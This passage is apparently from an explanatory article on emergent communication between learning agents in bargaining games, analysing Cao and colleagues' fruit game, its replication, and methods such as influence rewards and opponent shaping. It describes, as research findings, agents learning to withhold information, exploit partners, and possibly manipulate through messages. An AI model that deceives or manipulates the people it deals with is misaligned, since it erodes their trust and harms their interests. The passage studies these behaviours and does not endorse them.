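| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 | 72 |

A's opening proposal is invalid because it asks for four strawberries when there is only one. If A had asked for one, it would have scored 3 × 8 + 4 × 7 + 1 = 53, and B would have scored 2 × 8 + 1 × 3 = 19. In the last proposal, B asks for four peppers and one cherry, worth 4 × 8 + 1 × 3 = 35 to B. That leaves one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry, worth 8 + 4 × 7 + 1 = 37 to A. The transcript stops there, presumably because A accepted.

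The highest possible total is 77, reached when A gets all the cherries and B gets the strawberry. Both agents value the peppers at 8, so dividing them differently gives one agent only what the other loses and leaves the total unchanged. The cherries offer a gain from trade, because when B reduces its request from two cherries to one, it gives up 3 points and A gains 7.

The total hardly grows, so the agents mostly bargain over how to divide it. If A's first request is corrected to one strawberry, the totals for the four proposals are 72, 68, 73 and 72. But the proposals also convey information. By asking for four of the five peppers and only two of the five cherries, B suggests which fruit it prefers. A can trust this more than a non-binding claim, because B is bound by the proposal if A accepts it.

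Across all test games in this setting, the self-interested agents reached 87 percent of the maximum total. Each got a little over half of what the whole pool was worth to it, in roughly equal proportions, which is what Cao and colleagues mean by fair negotiation. For comparison, they note that people averaged 60 percent in a similar task by Lewis and colleagues. Between its first proposal and the final deal, A came down by 0.24 on this scale and B by 0.18.

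Proposals made later in a negotiation also had higher totals on average. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were adjusting to each other. This is suggestive, but games end at different times, so the averages for later turns come from a different mix of games than the average for the first turn.

### Self-interested agents with symbols

Average results for all four settings were as follows:

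| | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested: joint reward | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Self-interested: turns | 3.55 | 5.36 | 3.43 | 3.00 |
| Prosocial: joint reward | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Prosocial: turns | 3.10 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.27 |

A score of 0.75 is easy to reach. A piece of fruit is worth 5 points on average to any one agent, and 6.82 on average if it always goes to whichever of the two agents values it more. So if one agent takes the whole pool, the pair earns about 5 ÷ 6.82, or 73 percent of the maximum. If that agent leaves the other any fruit that is worth nothing to itself, the figure rises to about 80 percent.

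The self-interested agents with only symbols therefore did about as well as a pair in which one agent takes everything. Cao and colleagues found that one agent did take all the fruit, and that the agents alternated randomly in who took it. The agents' messages consisted mostly of a single symbol, so they can't have conveyed much.

However, the agents did behave differently when they could send symbols. Their games lasted 5.36 turns on average with symbols and 3.00 without any communication. The standard deviation without communication was 0.13, so almost all of those games ended on the same turn. The symbols may have affected who gave way and when, or they may have just disrupted training. Joint reward doesn't show which happened, because it is nearly the same whichever agent takes everything.

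The failure also has a cause unrelated to the difficulty of inventing a code. In the symbols-only setting, B can't see A's proposal, so B's decision to accept can't depend on it. A therefore earns the most by proposing to take the entire pool, or at least every item it can use, whatever its string has led B to expect. The same is true of B when A decides. Even if the two agents spoke perfect English, a self-interested agent that promised to leave the peppers would do better by proposing to take all of them. The agents therefore have no trade to arrange and can only compete over whose proposal is accepted.

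The setting with both channels is a fairer test of whether self-interested agents can benefit from symbols, because an agent could describe its values in symbols and then check whether the other made a suitable offer. The joint reward was 0.87, the same as with proposals alone, although it could have risen by up to 0.13. This result is better evidence for the researchers' view than the failure with symbols alone, but it doesn't show whether the agents had no incentive to talk or did not find a code that would have helped them. They may also have needed symbols less, since the proposals already revealed something about their values.

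### Prosocial agents

Two prosocial agents have the same goal, so they do not compete for the fruit, and a hidden proposal is no longer a threat to the agent that accepts it. They still have to find out which of them values each fruit more.

Prosocial agents that communicated only through symbols reached 99 percent of the maximum. Cao and colleagues describe this as learning to use cheap talk to find an optimal strategy. But prosocial agents without communication reached 95 percent, so the symbols added only four percentage points.

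Silence works well because an agent can make good guesses from its own values. If A knows only that B's values average 5, it can ask for every kind of fruit that it values at 5 or more. By the same arithmetic as before, this rule yields about 93 percent of the maximum. The agents can improve on it by choosing when to accept. An agent whose values are all close to 5 has little to contribute, so it could accept the other's unseen proposal, while one with very high or very low values could insist on its own. Nobody has shown that the silent agents used this strategy, but it would explain how they could do a little better than one agent guessing alone.

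Without symbols, the agents averaged five points below the maximum, so the four-point gain from symbols removed most of the shortfall. Symbols also made the results much more consistent. A quarter of silent games ended with 93 percent of the maximum or less, whereas with symbols at least three-quarters of games ended at the maximum, to within rounding. This difference is hard to see in the average because so many silent games already reached the maximum.

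Visible proposals seem to have made the prosocial agents worse off. The agents scored 0.93 with proposals alone, compared with 0.95 in silence, and 0.92 with both channels, compared with 0.99 with symbols alone. They could have matched the higher scores by ignoring the proposals, so training was not finding the best strategy available to them. Self-interested agents might miss good strategies in the same way.

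The advantage of symbols also depends on the turn limit. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues report that prosocial agents with a fixed limit of ten turns earned a joint reward of 0.95 with symbols and 0.96 with visible proposals. Symbols beat visible proposals only when the limit was random. The researchers had introduced the random limit to stop A from exploiting B, a problem that shouldn't arise between two prosocial agents. In ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), an informal and unfinished attempt to repeat the experiment from the paper's anonymous submission, prosocial agents did worse with symbols (about 0.83) than in silence (0.90 or more).

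### What the strings contained

A rise in reward shows that opening the channel helped, but not what the strings meant, so Cao and colleagues trained probes on the messages. For prosocial agents, the probe recovered B's values 81 percent of the time and A's 26 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent.

So B's strings contained a good deal of information about what B wanted, and A's contained almost none about what A wanted. Cao and colleagues conclude that the agents had taken on the roles of speaker and listener. This is a sensible division of labor, because it is enough for one agent to know both sets of values. It could work as follows:

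1. On turn 1, A sends a string that B can ignore.
2. On turn 2, B sends a string that describes its values.
3. On turn 3, A compares B's values with its own and proposes to take whatever it values more.
4. On turn 4, B accepts without seeing the proposal.

These games lasted 3.71 turns on average, which is at least compatible with this. B also has to fit everything into one string, because A's network does not retain earlier ones.

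The agents can earn 99 percent of the maximum reward with a code from which a probe recovers the values only 81 percent of the time, because A doesn't need to know B's exact values. In the round described at the start, with four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, A values a pepper at 1 and B values it at 7. If A mistakes the 7 for a 5, it still leaves the peppers to B. A mistake changes the split only when A misjudges which of them values an item more. This is most likely when the two values are close, and then the total falls only slightly. If A keeps the strawberry, which it values at 9 and B values at 10, the total drops by one point out of 73.

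The probe shows positive signaling by B, but not positive listening by A. Cao and colleagues didn't replace one of B's strings with another to see whether A's proposal changed. The higher reward is indirect evidence of listening, and Lowe and colleagues accept higher reward as a strong indicator that agents are using a channel.

Another possible explanation is that B's messages reveal its values by accident, as Lowe and colleagues found can happen in networks with shared features for talking and acting. Cao and colleagues' networks have a single hidden state behind all three outputs, and B's hidden state must represent B's values for B to make sensible proposals. But A's network has the same design, so such an accident should have made A's values readable too, and it mostly didn't.

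The other explanation is that the symbols raised the reward by helping the agents keep track of turns. With both channels closed, a network gets the same inputs on every turn of a game, because the pool and the network's values are constant and everything else is a dummy symbol. Opening the symbol channel lets the agents mark where they are in the game, for example by sending different kinds of string on the first and second turns. This could help them coordinate on who proposes and who accepts, even if the strings had nothing to do with peppers. The probe shows that B's strings did contain its values, but some of the four points could still come from better timing. A researcher who gives A a string from another game could separate the two effects by taking it from the same turn, which would preserve any information about timing and remove the information about values.

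For self-interested agents, the probe predicted the proposal with 94 percent accuracy. This is the highest of these figures, although these agents failed to communicate. One agent was taking everything, so the proposals hardly varied in kind and were easy to predict. For example, if 94 percent of deals left the proposer with nothing, a program that always predicted "nothing" would be right 94 percent of the time without reading the messages. The messages could not have contributed much in any case, because they consisted mostly of the same symbol.

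### Whether cooperation is necessary

Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that the contrast between the two kinds of agent suggests "that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". They connect this with a hypothesis from research on the evolution of language, citing Nowak and Krakauer (1999). The claim has been influential. Lazaridou and Baroni summarized the experiment in 2020 as showing that self-interested agents coordinate only through the proposals. They also mention a similar failure from 2019, when self-interested agents did not learn to use cheap talk in social dilemmas played out over many steps. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, still calls cooperation "crucial for communication to arise", although it also cites work in which competition improved the agents' codes.

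The experiment supports only the claim that, in this game and with these networks, a fully shared reward led to informative strings and a fully private one did not. The pairs were either completely self-interested or completely prosocial, so the results can't show how much cooperation is needed. A further experiment in the same paper put an agent in a community with different levels of prosociality. In the circle game described earlier, networks that each minimized only their own loss did exchange information when their interests partly conflicted.

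Changing the reward changed more than the agents' willingness to be honest. In the symbols-only setting, a self-interested proposer has a reason to take everything in a proposal the other agent can't see, whatever either has said. This would make messages useless even if the agents could easily give them a meaning. The comparison with visible proposals doesn't isolate the role of meaning, because those proposals are also binding. It would have helped to include a channel for announcing a division without committing to it, since those messages would have had a meaning from the start. If self-interested agents had ignored that channel too, the problem would have been a lack of credibility rather than meaning.

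Cao and colleagues also overstate what game theory shows. They read Crawford and Sobel as finding that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. But in the standard case of Crawford and Sobel's model, imprecise messages remain possible until b, which measures how far interests diverge, reaches 1/4. The fruit game has no single value of b, and there is no conflict at all when A wants only cherries and B wants only peppers.

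Noukhovitch and colleagues, who later challenged the claim that cooperation is necessary, could not reproduce one of the original results. They did not have the original code, which is not public.

### The conjecture about repeated play

Cao and colleagues suggest that self-interested agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, so rational players betray each other, even though both would do better if neither did. If they play repeatedly, each can punish a betrayal in the next round, so cooperation can be worthwhile. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would likewise make cheap talk more trustworthy, because an agent could punish a partner whose proposal did not match its message.

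This would address the problem of hidden proposals. An agent that promised to leave the peppers and then took them would gain in that game but lose in later ones. For this to work, an agent must be able to remember its partner's message, find out afterward what the partner proposed, and respond in a later game, none of which the original networks could do.

Later experiments suggest that repetition is not enough unless the way the agents learn also changes. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on repeated games, two of which descend from the fruit game. In the first, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to an agent, both agents know all the values, and they make their proposals at the same time. If they ask for more than is available, the game divides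 the items in proportion to their requests.

A hypothetical round with ten hats and ten books shows why this is a dilemma. A hat is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and a book is worth 1 to A and 10 to B.

| | B asks for books only | B asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for hats only | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 105 |
| A asks for everything | A 105, B 50 | A 55, B 55 |

Each agent gains 5 points by asking for everything, whatever the other does. If both do so, each gets 55 points instead of 100. Piche and colleagues found that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, converged on greedy play, even though each could respond in later rounds to what the other had done.

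*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already reported this result with much smaller networks in a similar version of the game. Agents trained on a shared reward did well with each other, but self-interested agents exploited them. A prosocial reward may therefore help agents cooperate during training but leave them vulnerable to partners that were not trained the same way.

The same work introduced a learning rule that does better, and Piche and colleagues adapted it for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move according to its advantage, meaning how much better the move turned out for the agent than its average move in that situation. The new rule adds a second term:

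own advantage + β × (partner's advantage) × (sum of own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more)

If an agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, so the rule also strengthens moves that benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the rule strengthens moves that hurt the partner. The constant β sets the strength of this effect. The agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, which is the kind of threat Cao and colleagues had in mind. With this rule, the agents earned more together, and greedy partners could not easily exploit them. The rule requires access to the partner's advantages during training, but not afterward.

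Only Piche and colleagues' other game, Trust-and-Split, includes messages. Two agents divide coins, and each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The hands determine how much each agent values the coins. Each agent sends one message and then proposes a split. Before the next round, the game reveals both hands and both proposals, so an agent can discover that its partner lied. Although these conditions are close to those Cao and colleagues proposed, ordinary reinforcement learning again produced greedy play. The new rule led to cooperation.

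This supports the part of the conjecture about trust, provided the agents learn in a way that accounts for reciprocity. It doesn't test whether repeated play would help agents create meanings, because the language models wrote in ordinary words. A partner who claimed to hold rock and turned out to hold scissors had plainly lied. A string such as 6 4 7 can't be a lie until the agents agree on what it means, so the threat of punishment can keep agents honest once they share a code, but it doesn't explain how they would arrive at one.

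## The repeat of the experiment and its different explanation

Cao and colleagues suggested two reasons why self-interested agents failed to use the symbols: their interests conflicted too much, and they had no memory of earlier games. Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the fruit game and proposed a third. They argue that the agents could have learned to communicate, but that one of them did better without communication.

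### What the repeat reproduced

Noukhovitch and colleagues wrote their own program with help from the original authors, one of whom, Angeliki Lazaridou, also co-wrote the repeat. They used the original settings, including the random turn limit, a vocabulary of 11 symbols and strings of up to six. Once the program worked, they spent several weeks trying to match the one result that clearly differed.

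| Self-interested agents | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Even split | Nearly even, A slightly ahead |
| Both channels | Even split | Nearly even, A slightly ahead |
| Neither channel | B takes nearly everything | A takes nearly everything |
| Symbols only | Roughly even on average, but unstable | A takes nearly everything |

The two experiments disagree less about symbols than they appear to, because in both, one agent took all the fruit. In the original, the agents randomly alternated in taking it, so the split was even only on average, whereas in the repeat A consistently took it. But opening the symbol channel changed who won in the original and made almost no difference in the repeat. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider their result more plausible, since an agent that wins without communication has no reason to give up its advantage. They do not explain how the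 original result arose.

Without communication, B won in the original experiment but A won in the repeat. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute A's success to the advantage of moving first in an ultimatum game, and they found that a random turn limit didn't remove it. The comparison is loose, because the second player in an ultimatum game sees the offer. When neither agent can see the other's proposals, either could win, because if one never accepts anything, the other can only accept its proposal blind or let the time run out. The original games lasted 3.00 turns on average, which is consistent with A proposing, B making a counterproposal and A accepting it. Small differences in training may determine which agent gives way.

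Training settings can greatly affect scores in this game. In ASAPP Research's unfinished attempt, self-interested agents with both channels scored about 0.25 with one set of bonuses for varied choices and at least 0.80 with smaller bonuses. ASAPP Research gave no result for self-interested agents with symbols alone, so its attempt can't help decide between the other two.

### The masking test

When agents ignore a channel, they may simply have failed to invent a code. To check this, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the strings with messages that required almost no learning:

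1. An agent chooses its proposal as usual, for example no peppers, five cherries and one strawberry.
2. The part of its network that used to write strings now makes three yes-or-no choices, one for each kind of fruit.
3. The other agent receives the proposal with a 0 in place of each number that the first agent chose to hide. If the first agent revealed only the cherries, the message is 0, 5, 0.
4. The other agent accepts or makes its own proposal, as before.

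(The formula in the paper multiplies the mask by the symbol for the agent's values, but the text describes masking the proposal.)

An agent could reveal its whole proposal by choosing "yes" three times in every game. It chose from only eight masks, compared with almost 1.8 million strings of six symbols. Yet the rewards were the same as with symbols, and A still took nearly everything. B tended to reveal its proposals, while A hid all of its own.

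Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that A had learned to withhold information. When B can't see A's proposal, A gets nearly everything. When B can see it, the split is nearly even, because B can refuse a greedy proposal. If A revealed that it wanted the whole pool, B would lose nothing by refusing, and A's reward would fall. Training A on its own reward therefore pushes it toward withholding information. Noukhovitch and colleagues expect the same of any agent that dominates without communication and does worse when information is shared.

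The test is good evidence that the difficulty of learning to share proposals wasn't the main reason the agents didn't share them. But hiding is A's best policy only if B accepts hidden proposals. Suppose B refused every proposal that contained a hidden number, assuming that A was asking for everything. A would then have to reveal its proposal to get any deal, and the two could bargain as they do when proposals are visible. This outcome looks stable too, since B loses nothing by refusing a proposal that leaves it with nothing. However, an agent that learns from its own reward has little reason to start refusing. Until A changes its behavior, each refusal risks ending the game without a deal, in which case B loses whatever little A would have left it.

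Masked messages also differ from cheap talk, because an agent can hide its proposal but can't announce a false one. In the symbols-only game, A has an interest in silence and B has no reason to trust promises about a proposal it can't see. Either alone could keep the channel unused. The masking test removes the trust problem and shows that A still prefers silence. But that preference doesn't explain why symbols also brought no benefit when the agents could see each other's proposals, since neither agent dominates in that setting.

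### A rule that rewards agreement

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how the game ends, because they thought B learned too easily to accept whatever A proposed. In the original, each agent has a separate output for accepting a proposal. The new version ignores that output, and an agent instead accepts by exactly repeating the other's last proposal, which ends the game.

This removes A's advantage when proposals are hidden, because B can't repeat a proposal it hasn't seen except by guessing. With four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, there are 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible divisions. If A insists on a greedy one and tells B nothing, the game will probably run out of time and neither agent will get anything.

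Under the new rule, both agents did badly without communication. With symbols alone, each earned a clearly higher average reward, so both benefited from the channel. With visible proposals, the results were much as before, except that B was now slightly ahead. Noukhovitch and colleagues present this as successful communication between self-interested agents after a small change to the game.

The modification is small as a piece of programming, but it has a large effect on the incentives. Take the round described at the start, in which a pepper, a cherry and a strawberry are worth 1, 7 and 9 to A and 7, 0 and 10 to B. To simplify, the agents consider only two divisions. In both, A gets the cherries and B gets the peppers, so they differ only in who gets the strawberry. The table shows A's payoff first:

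| | B proposes that A gets the strawberry | B proposes that B gets the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes that A gets the strawberry | 44, 28 | 0, 0 |
| A proposes that B gets the strawberry | 0, 0 | 35, 38 |

The agents disagree about which division is better, but both prefer either one to no deal. Under the old rule, A could get 48 points by secretly proposing to take the whole pool and waiting for B to accept. Under the new rule, A needs B to name the same division, so the two now have a common interest in agreeing.

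The new rule also makes announcements more believable. Suppose A sends a string that B understands as a claim to the strawberry, and B is ready to accept it. A then gains nothing by proposing a different division, because the proposals wouldn't match. The rule therefore gives A a reason to send messages and gives B a reason to believe them, and the experiment can't show which of these reasons was missing in the original game.

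The repeat of the experiment does show that agents can benefit from an ungrounded channel without a shared reward, since each agent still learned only from the value of its own share. This counts against Cao and colleagues' claim that cooperation is necessary, if cooperation means a prosocial reward, but fits the weaker claim that agents need some interests in common, which Noukhovitch and colleagues accept.

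The only evidence that the symbols meant anything comes from rewards. The experiment compared agents trained with and without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend, so the agents were probably using the strings for something. But different uses could have raised their rewards. A string might have encoded the sender's hidden proposal, since six symbols are more than enough for three numbers from 0 to 5. It might also have described the sender's values, or been a cue to name some default division, such as half of each kind of fruit, rounded down.

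Agents could settle on such a default without exchanging messages, because both see the pool. The silent agents' poor results suggest they didn't find a good one, so the symbols may have helped partly by making up for a failure of training. A researcher could learn more by giving B a string A sent in another game with the same pool. If the strings encode proposals, B's next proposal should move toward the one A made in that other game.

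*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) shows that rewards can overstate how much meaning agents share. In its simulation, which doesn't involve bargaining, agents can succeed even when the receiver hasn't done what the sender intended. As the agents in a group of three came to understand each other, the rate of such successful misunderstandings fell from 44 percent after 100 episodes to 27 percent after 500 and 6 percent after 5,000. The average reward was already 0.75 at 500 episodes, but that figure alone wouldn't have revealed how often the agents still misunderstood each other.

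It is also unclear whether the bargaining agents' symbols had stable meanings. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the learning with symbols as "slightly chaotic" and the total reward as low, which they attribute to the game being highly competitive. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the same conflicts of interest did better when they could see each other's proposals. A crude or shifting code could also keep the total reward low.

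There is reason to expect such instability because both agents are changing at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a learning agent can treat its partner as part of a fixed environment only while the partner stays the same. The agents' average reward could stay above the silent agents' even if their code kept changing, much as Calvano and colleagues' sender conveyed information while its messages kept changing meaning.

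### Rewarding influence

Other researchers have tried to get agents to use a channel by changing how the agents learn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for messages that changed what others did. Groups of five agents collected apples in two simulated worlds. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Each agent does best in the short term by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others.

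At every step, each agent also sends one symbol to all the others. The output that chooses the symbol learns from this reward:

reward = α × (reward from the game) + β × (influence)

Influence measures how far the message actually sent moves the receiver's action probabilities from their average. It is the part of Lowe and colleagues' causal influence formula that concerns that message. The sender is rewarded with the sum of its influence on all the other agents. Suppose agent A in the fruit game asks for peppers half the time on average, but only 10 percent of the time after B sends a 6. B's influence reward for that 6 would be 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.53 bits. In Jaques and colleagues' agents, the output that chooses actions other than messages learns only from the game.

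Groups that received the influence reward for their messages reached a collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary learners without a channel. Agents with a channel but no influence reward also earned less for most of training. Their symbols were less consistently related to their own actions, and other agents hardly responded to the symbols.

The evidence that agents listened is weaker than these results suggest. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's next action depended strongly on another's symbol only when influence was at or above its average, which was less than 10 percent of the time. Choosing those moments makes such a result almost inevitable, because influence measures how much a message changes an action. They also reported the highest score for any pair in the group, so most pairs may have coordinated less. More convincingly,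 the agents that responded most to messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, which suggests that the messages were useful to them.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful, because receivers learn only from the game and will ignore messages that don't benefit them. They acknowledge that this may depend on repeated contact, because an agent that lies will lose its influence over time but might get away with a lie in a single encounter. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that influence can't be used to distinguish communication from manipulation.

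The influence reward raises a further difficulty in bargaining because it changes what the sender is trying to achieve. In the pepper example, B earns 0.53 bits for its 6 whether it values peppers at 9 or at 0. In Cleanup, the best setting Jaques and colleagues found had α = 0, so the output that chose messages didn't learn from apples, and lying about them couldn't increase its reward. The same method might get A to reveal its proposals in the fruit game. But it would train A's messages for something other than A's share, so A could end up with less fruit than if it had kept quiet.

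### Biases toward signaling and listening

With influence rewards, the sender is rewarded for getting a response. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead pushed the sender to send different messages in different situations and the receiver to react to them. They wanted to break the deadlock in which neither agent has a reason to start using the channel. They point out that the usual bonus for varied choices makes this deadlock worse, because it encourages the sender to keep sending random symbols.

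The signaling bias adds this term to what the sender tries to maximize:

λ × H(m) − (H(m | x) − target)²

H(m) is the entropy of the sender's messages overall, and H(m | x) is their entropy once one knows what the sender has seen and done. The first part rewards a varied vocabulary. The second rewards messages that are fairly predictable from the sender's situation. Eccles and colleagues usually set the target to half the maximum entropy, because pushing the sender toward complete predictability led to poor results. The listening bias rewards the receiver for a large difference between its action probabilities with and without the messages:

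Σ |p(a with messages) − p(a without messages)|

Neither term requires the messages to be useful. Eccles and colleagues expected ordinary reward to turn an active channel into a useful one.

In their first task, the sender and receiver each saw a different handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum. The second, Treasure Hunt, involved two agents in a set of tunnels. One could find the treasure easily but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs for each setting and counted the runs that clearly did better than agents could do without communication:

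| Added to ordinary training | Sum of two digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Influence reward for the sender | 0% | No significant gain in reward |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Signaling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% |

The failure of the influence reward limits what one can conclude from Jaques and colleagues' success. Eccles and colleagues explain that, for any given receiver, the sender can maximize its influence while ignoring what it sees, by always sending whichever symbol produces the strongest reaction. The receiver then learns nothing from the symbol.

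Eccles and colleagues also tested whether the receiver acted on the symbols in Treasure Hunt. In a typical successful run, when the sender used one symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced all later messages with that symbol. The receiver took 36 steps on average to approach the rightmost tunnel, compared with 101 with the original messages. The bargaining experiments lack this kind of direct evidence for meaning. The code was still limited, since the sender reported on only one of the four tunnels.

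The agents in both tasks shared a reward, so they had no reason to hide information or mislead each other, and the results address only the difficulty of finding a code. Eccles and colleagues warn that in a game with conflicting interests, either bias could make an agent easier to exploit. They think the problem may be limited, because the biases mainly serve to get communication started. In the fruit game, researchers could train self-interested agents with both biases at first and then remove the biases. If the agents kept using the symbols, their earlier silence was probably a failure to learn. If A stopped sending informative strings, that would support the explanation based on its interests.

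A related method also depends on a shared goal. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), agents first had to find the places where a channel worked. A sender that knew which of two exits was correct had to reach a working phone booth before it could tell the receiver. Lo and colleagues rewarded the sender for being where its actions could affect what the receiver observed, and then trained the pair to develop a code. Their method did better than existing ones, but it didn't have to handle a sender that preferred to avoid the booth.

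### Repeated play and learning about the opponent

Memory doesn't necessarily lead to communication. Lowe and colleagues' agents with a memory of five rounds also valued future rewards, but their messages still matched their actions only as a by-product of shared features.

In theory, repetition can make a sender more honest. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a sender and a receiver who play forever, with the truth eventually coming out. The receiver could believe the sender until its first lie and ignore all its messages after that, and this threat could keep the sender honest. But after a lie, both might gain by agreeing to start afresh, so the threat may not be credible. The paper proves that if strategies have to withstand such renegotiation, the receiver's payoff always falls short, by some margin, of the best that repetition would otherwise allow.

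As a next step, Cao and colleagues proposed agents that take account of how their opponent learns, an approach now called opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes such an agent as one that assumes the other players are also learning and tries to influence what they learn. Some methods assume a particular learning rule for the opponent, while others treat the opponent's whole course of learning as a larger game. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that existing opponent-shaping methods implicitly reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Piche and colleagues adapted that paper's rule for doing so.

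Opponent shaping could matter for the masking test. An ordinary learner in B's position has little reason to refuse hidden proposals, because refusing them reduces its reward before A has changed its behavior. An agent that foresaw how A would respond to repeated refusals could accept that loss to teach A to reveal its proposals.

It could also use the same ability to exploit its partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to shape their opponents in repeated games where each side picks from a few actions. The shaping agent averaged 2.98 points per step to its opponent's 1.01 in one game, and 0.99 to −0.99 in another. If such an agent had a symbol channel, it might steer its partner toward a code that revealed the partner's values but hid the agent's.

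These experiments measure reward and cooperation, which don't show whether a symbol has acquired a meaning. In Piche and colleagues' coin-splitting game, self-interested learners negotiate and send messages, but they write in ordinary words, which already have meanings. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses an arbitrary signal, which members of a population may send before deciding whether to help each other. The signal is called cooperative, but one strategy is to send it and then always refuse to help, so what it predicts depends on which strategies are common.

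Researchers who find that a channel changes behavior also have to check whether the content of the messages caused the change. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models in repeated games, tests this by separating the effect of a message's strategic content from the effect of receiving any text at all. Noukhovitch and colleagues only compare rewards with and without symbols, so they can't separate these effects.

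## From one pair to a community

When two prosocial agents in the fruit game developed a code, it had to work only for that pair, and such a code may be useless to other agents. Cao and colleagues investigated this in a further experiment, in which one agent bargained with many partners. It is the only bargaining experiment in this section, and all the other results come from cooperative games and tasks, in which no agent gains by misleading another.

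### One agent and ten partners

Cao and colleagues trained a fixed agent against a community of ten others. In each training episode, the computer picked one community member at random, the pair played 128 games, and both networks learned from the results. The community members never played each other. Either one or five of the ten were prosocial, and the rest were self-interested. In some runs, the fixed agent could see a number that identified its current partner. In the final tests, it played 1,280 games with each prosocial partner and none with the self-interested ones.

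A self-interested fixed agent did much better with name tags when proposals were visible, presumably because it learned which partners would give way. When agents exchanged only proposals and one partner was prosocial, adding tags raised the share a first-moving agent got of the pool's value to it from 81 to 96 percent. With symbols only, it got at least 97 percent with or without tags. Its partners couldn't see how greedy its proposals were in that setting, so the high share is no sign of a code.

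When the fixed agent was prosocial too, Cao and colleagues measured the joint reward. With symbols only, the results were:

| | A fixed, one prosocial partner | A fixed, five | B fixed, one | B fixed, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name tags | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Name tags | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Cao and colleagues report that a language developed in only one of these communities, the one that scored 0.98. They also describe that community as the only one to beat the 0.95 that isolated prosocial pairs scored with both channels closed, but their own figures for the others include 0.97 and 0.96. The margins are small, and another training run might put the communities in a different order. The 0.95 is also only a rough comparison, because it comes from pairs that had only ever played each other. A community with both channels closed would have been a better one, but they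 don't report it.

Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags prevented a language because training got stuck in a mediocre strategy. Agents that can tell from the tags which partners are prosocial can manage without the symbols. The fixed agent did learn to tell them apart, since its internal representations of its partners clustered by how each was rewarded. But a tag doesn't reveal how much a partner values peppers in the current game, so A could still gain by listening.

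The explanation works better if the strings in the untagged community served partly to identify prosocial partners, like Robson's secret handshake. A could then accept hidden proposals from partners that sent the right kind of string and insist on its own proposals with everyone else. Cao and colleagues report probing the messages only for isolated pairs, so it is unclear whether the strings in the community described the partners' values, their type or both.

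### Five partners without a common vocabulary

Cao and colleagues then checked whether the five prosocial partners in the 0.98 community used the symbols in the same way. They ranked each partner's pairs of adjacent symbols by frequency and calculated the correlation between every two partners' rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The ten correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.27 and averaged 0.01, about what unrelated rankings would produce. The partners had no common vocabulary, even though they had all learned with the same agent A.

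Frequency is only indirect evidence of meaning, because two agents could favor the same symbols and use them for different things. But all five partners faced the same mix of pools and values, so if they had used the same strings for the same values, the symbols they used most should have matched.

The reward gave the partners no reason to use the same code. A partner does well if A understands it, and it never has to understand another partner. A does well if it understands each partner separately. With name tags, A could treat a 6 as "I value peppers" from one partner and "I don't want cherries" from another. Without tags, it could often work out the partner from the string itself. For example, if one partner began every string with 6 and another began every string with 2, A could use the first symbol to tell which code to apply.

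An agent's three values can form 1,330 combinations, and there are almost 1.8 million possible strings. A could therefore use a separate string for every combination with each of more than 1,300 partners, without reusing any. Together, these strings would form one large code with many synonyms for each combination. A single code for all partners would be quicker to learn, but the reward doesn't depend on how quickly A learns.

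### What a third agent changes

*Successful Misunderstandings* uses a cooperative signaling game to show that the pattern of contact can matter more than the number of agents. The sender sees whether the state is red or green and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did. The agents swap roles from game to game and don't know in advance which act suits which state.

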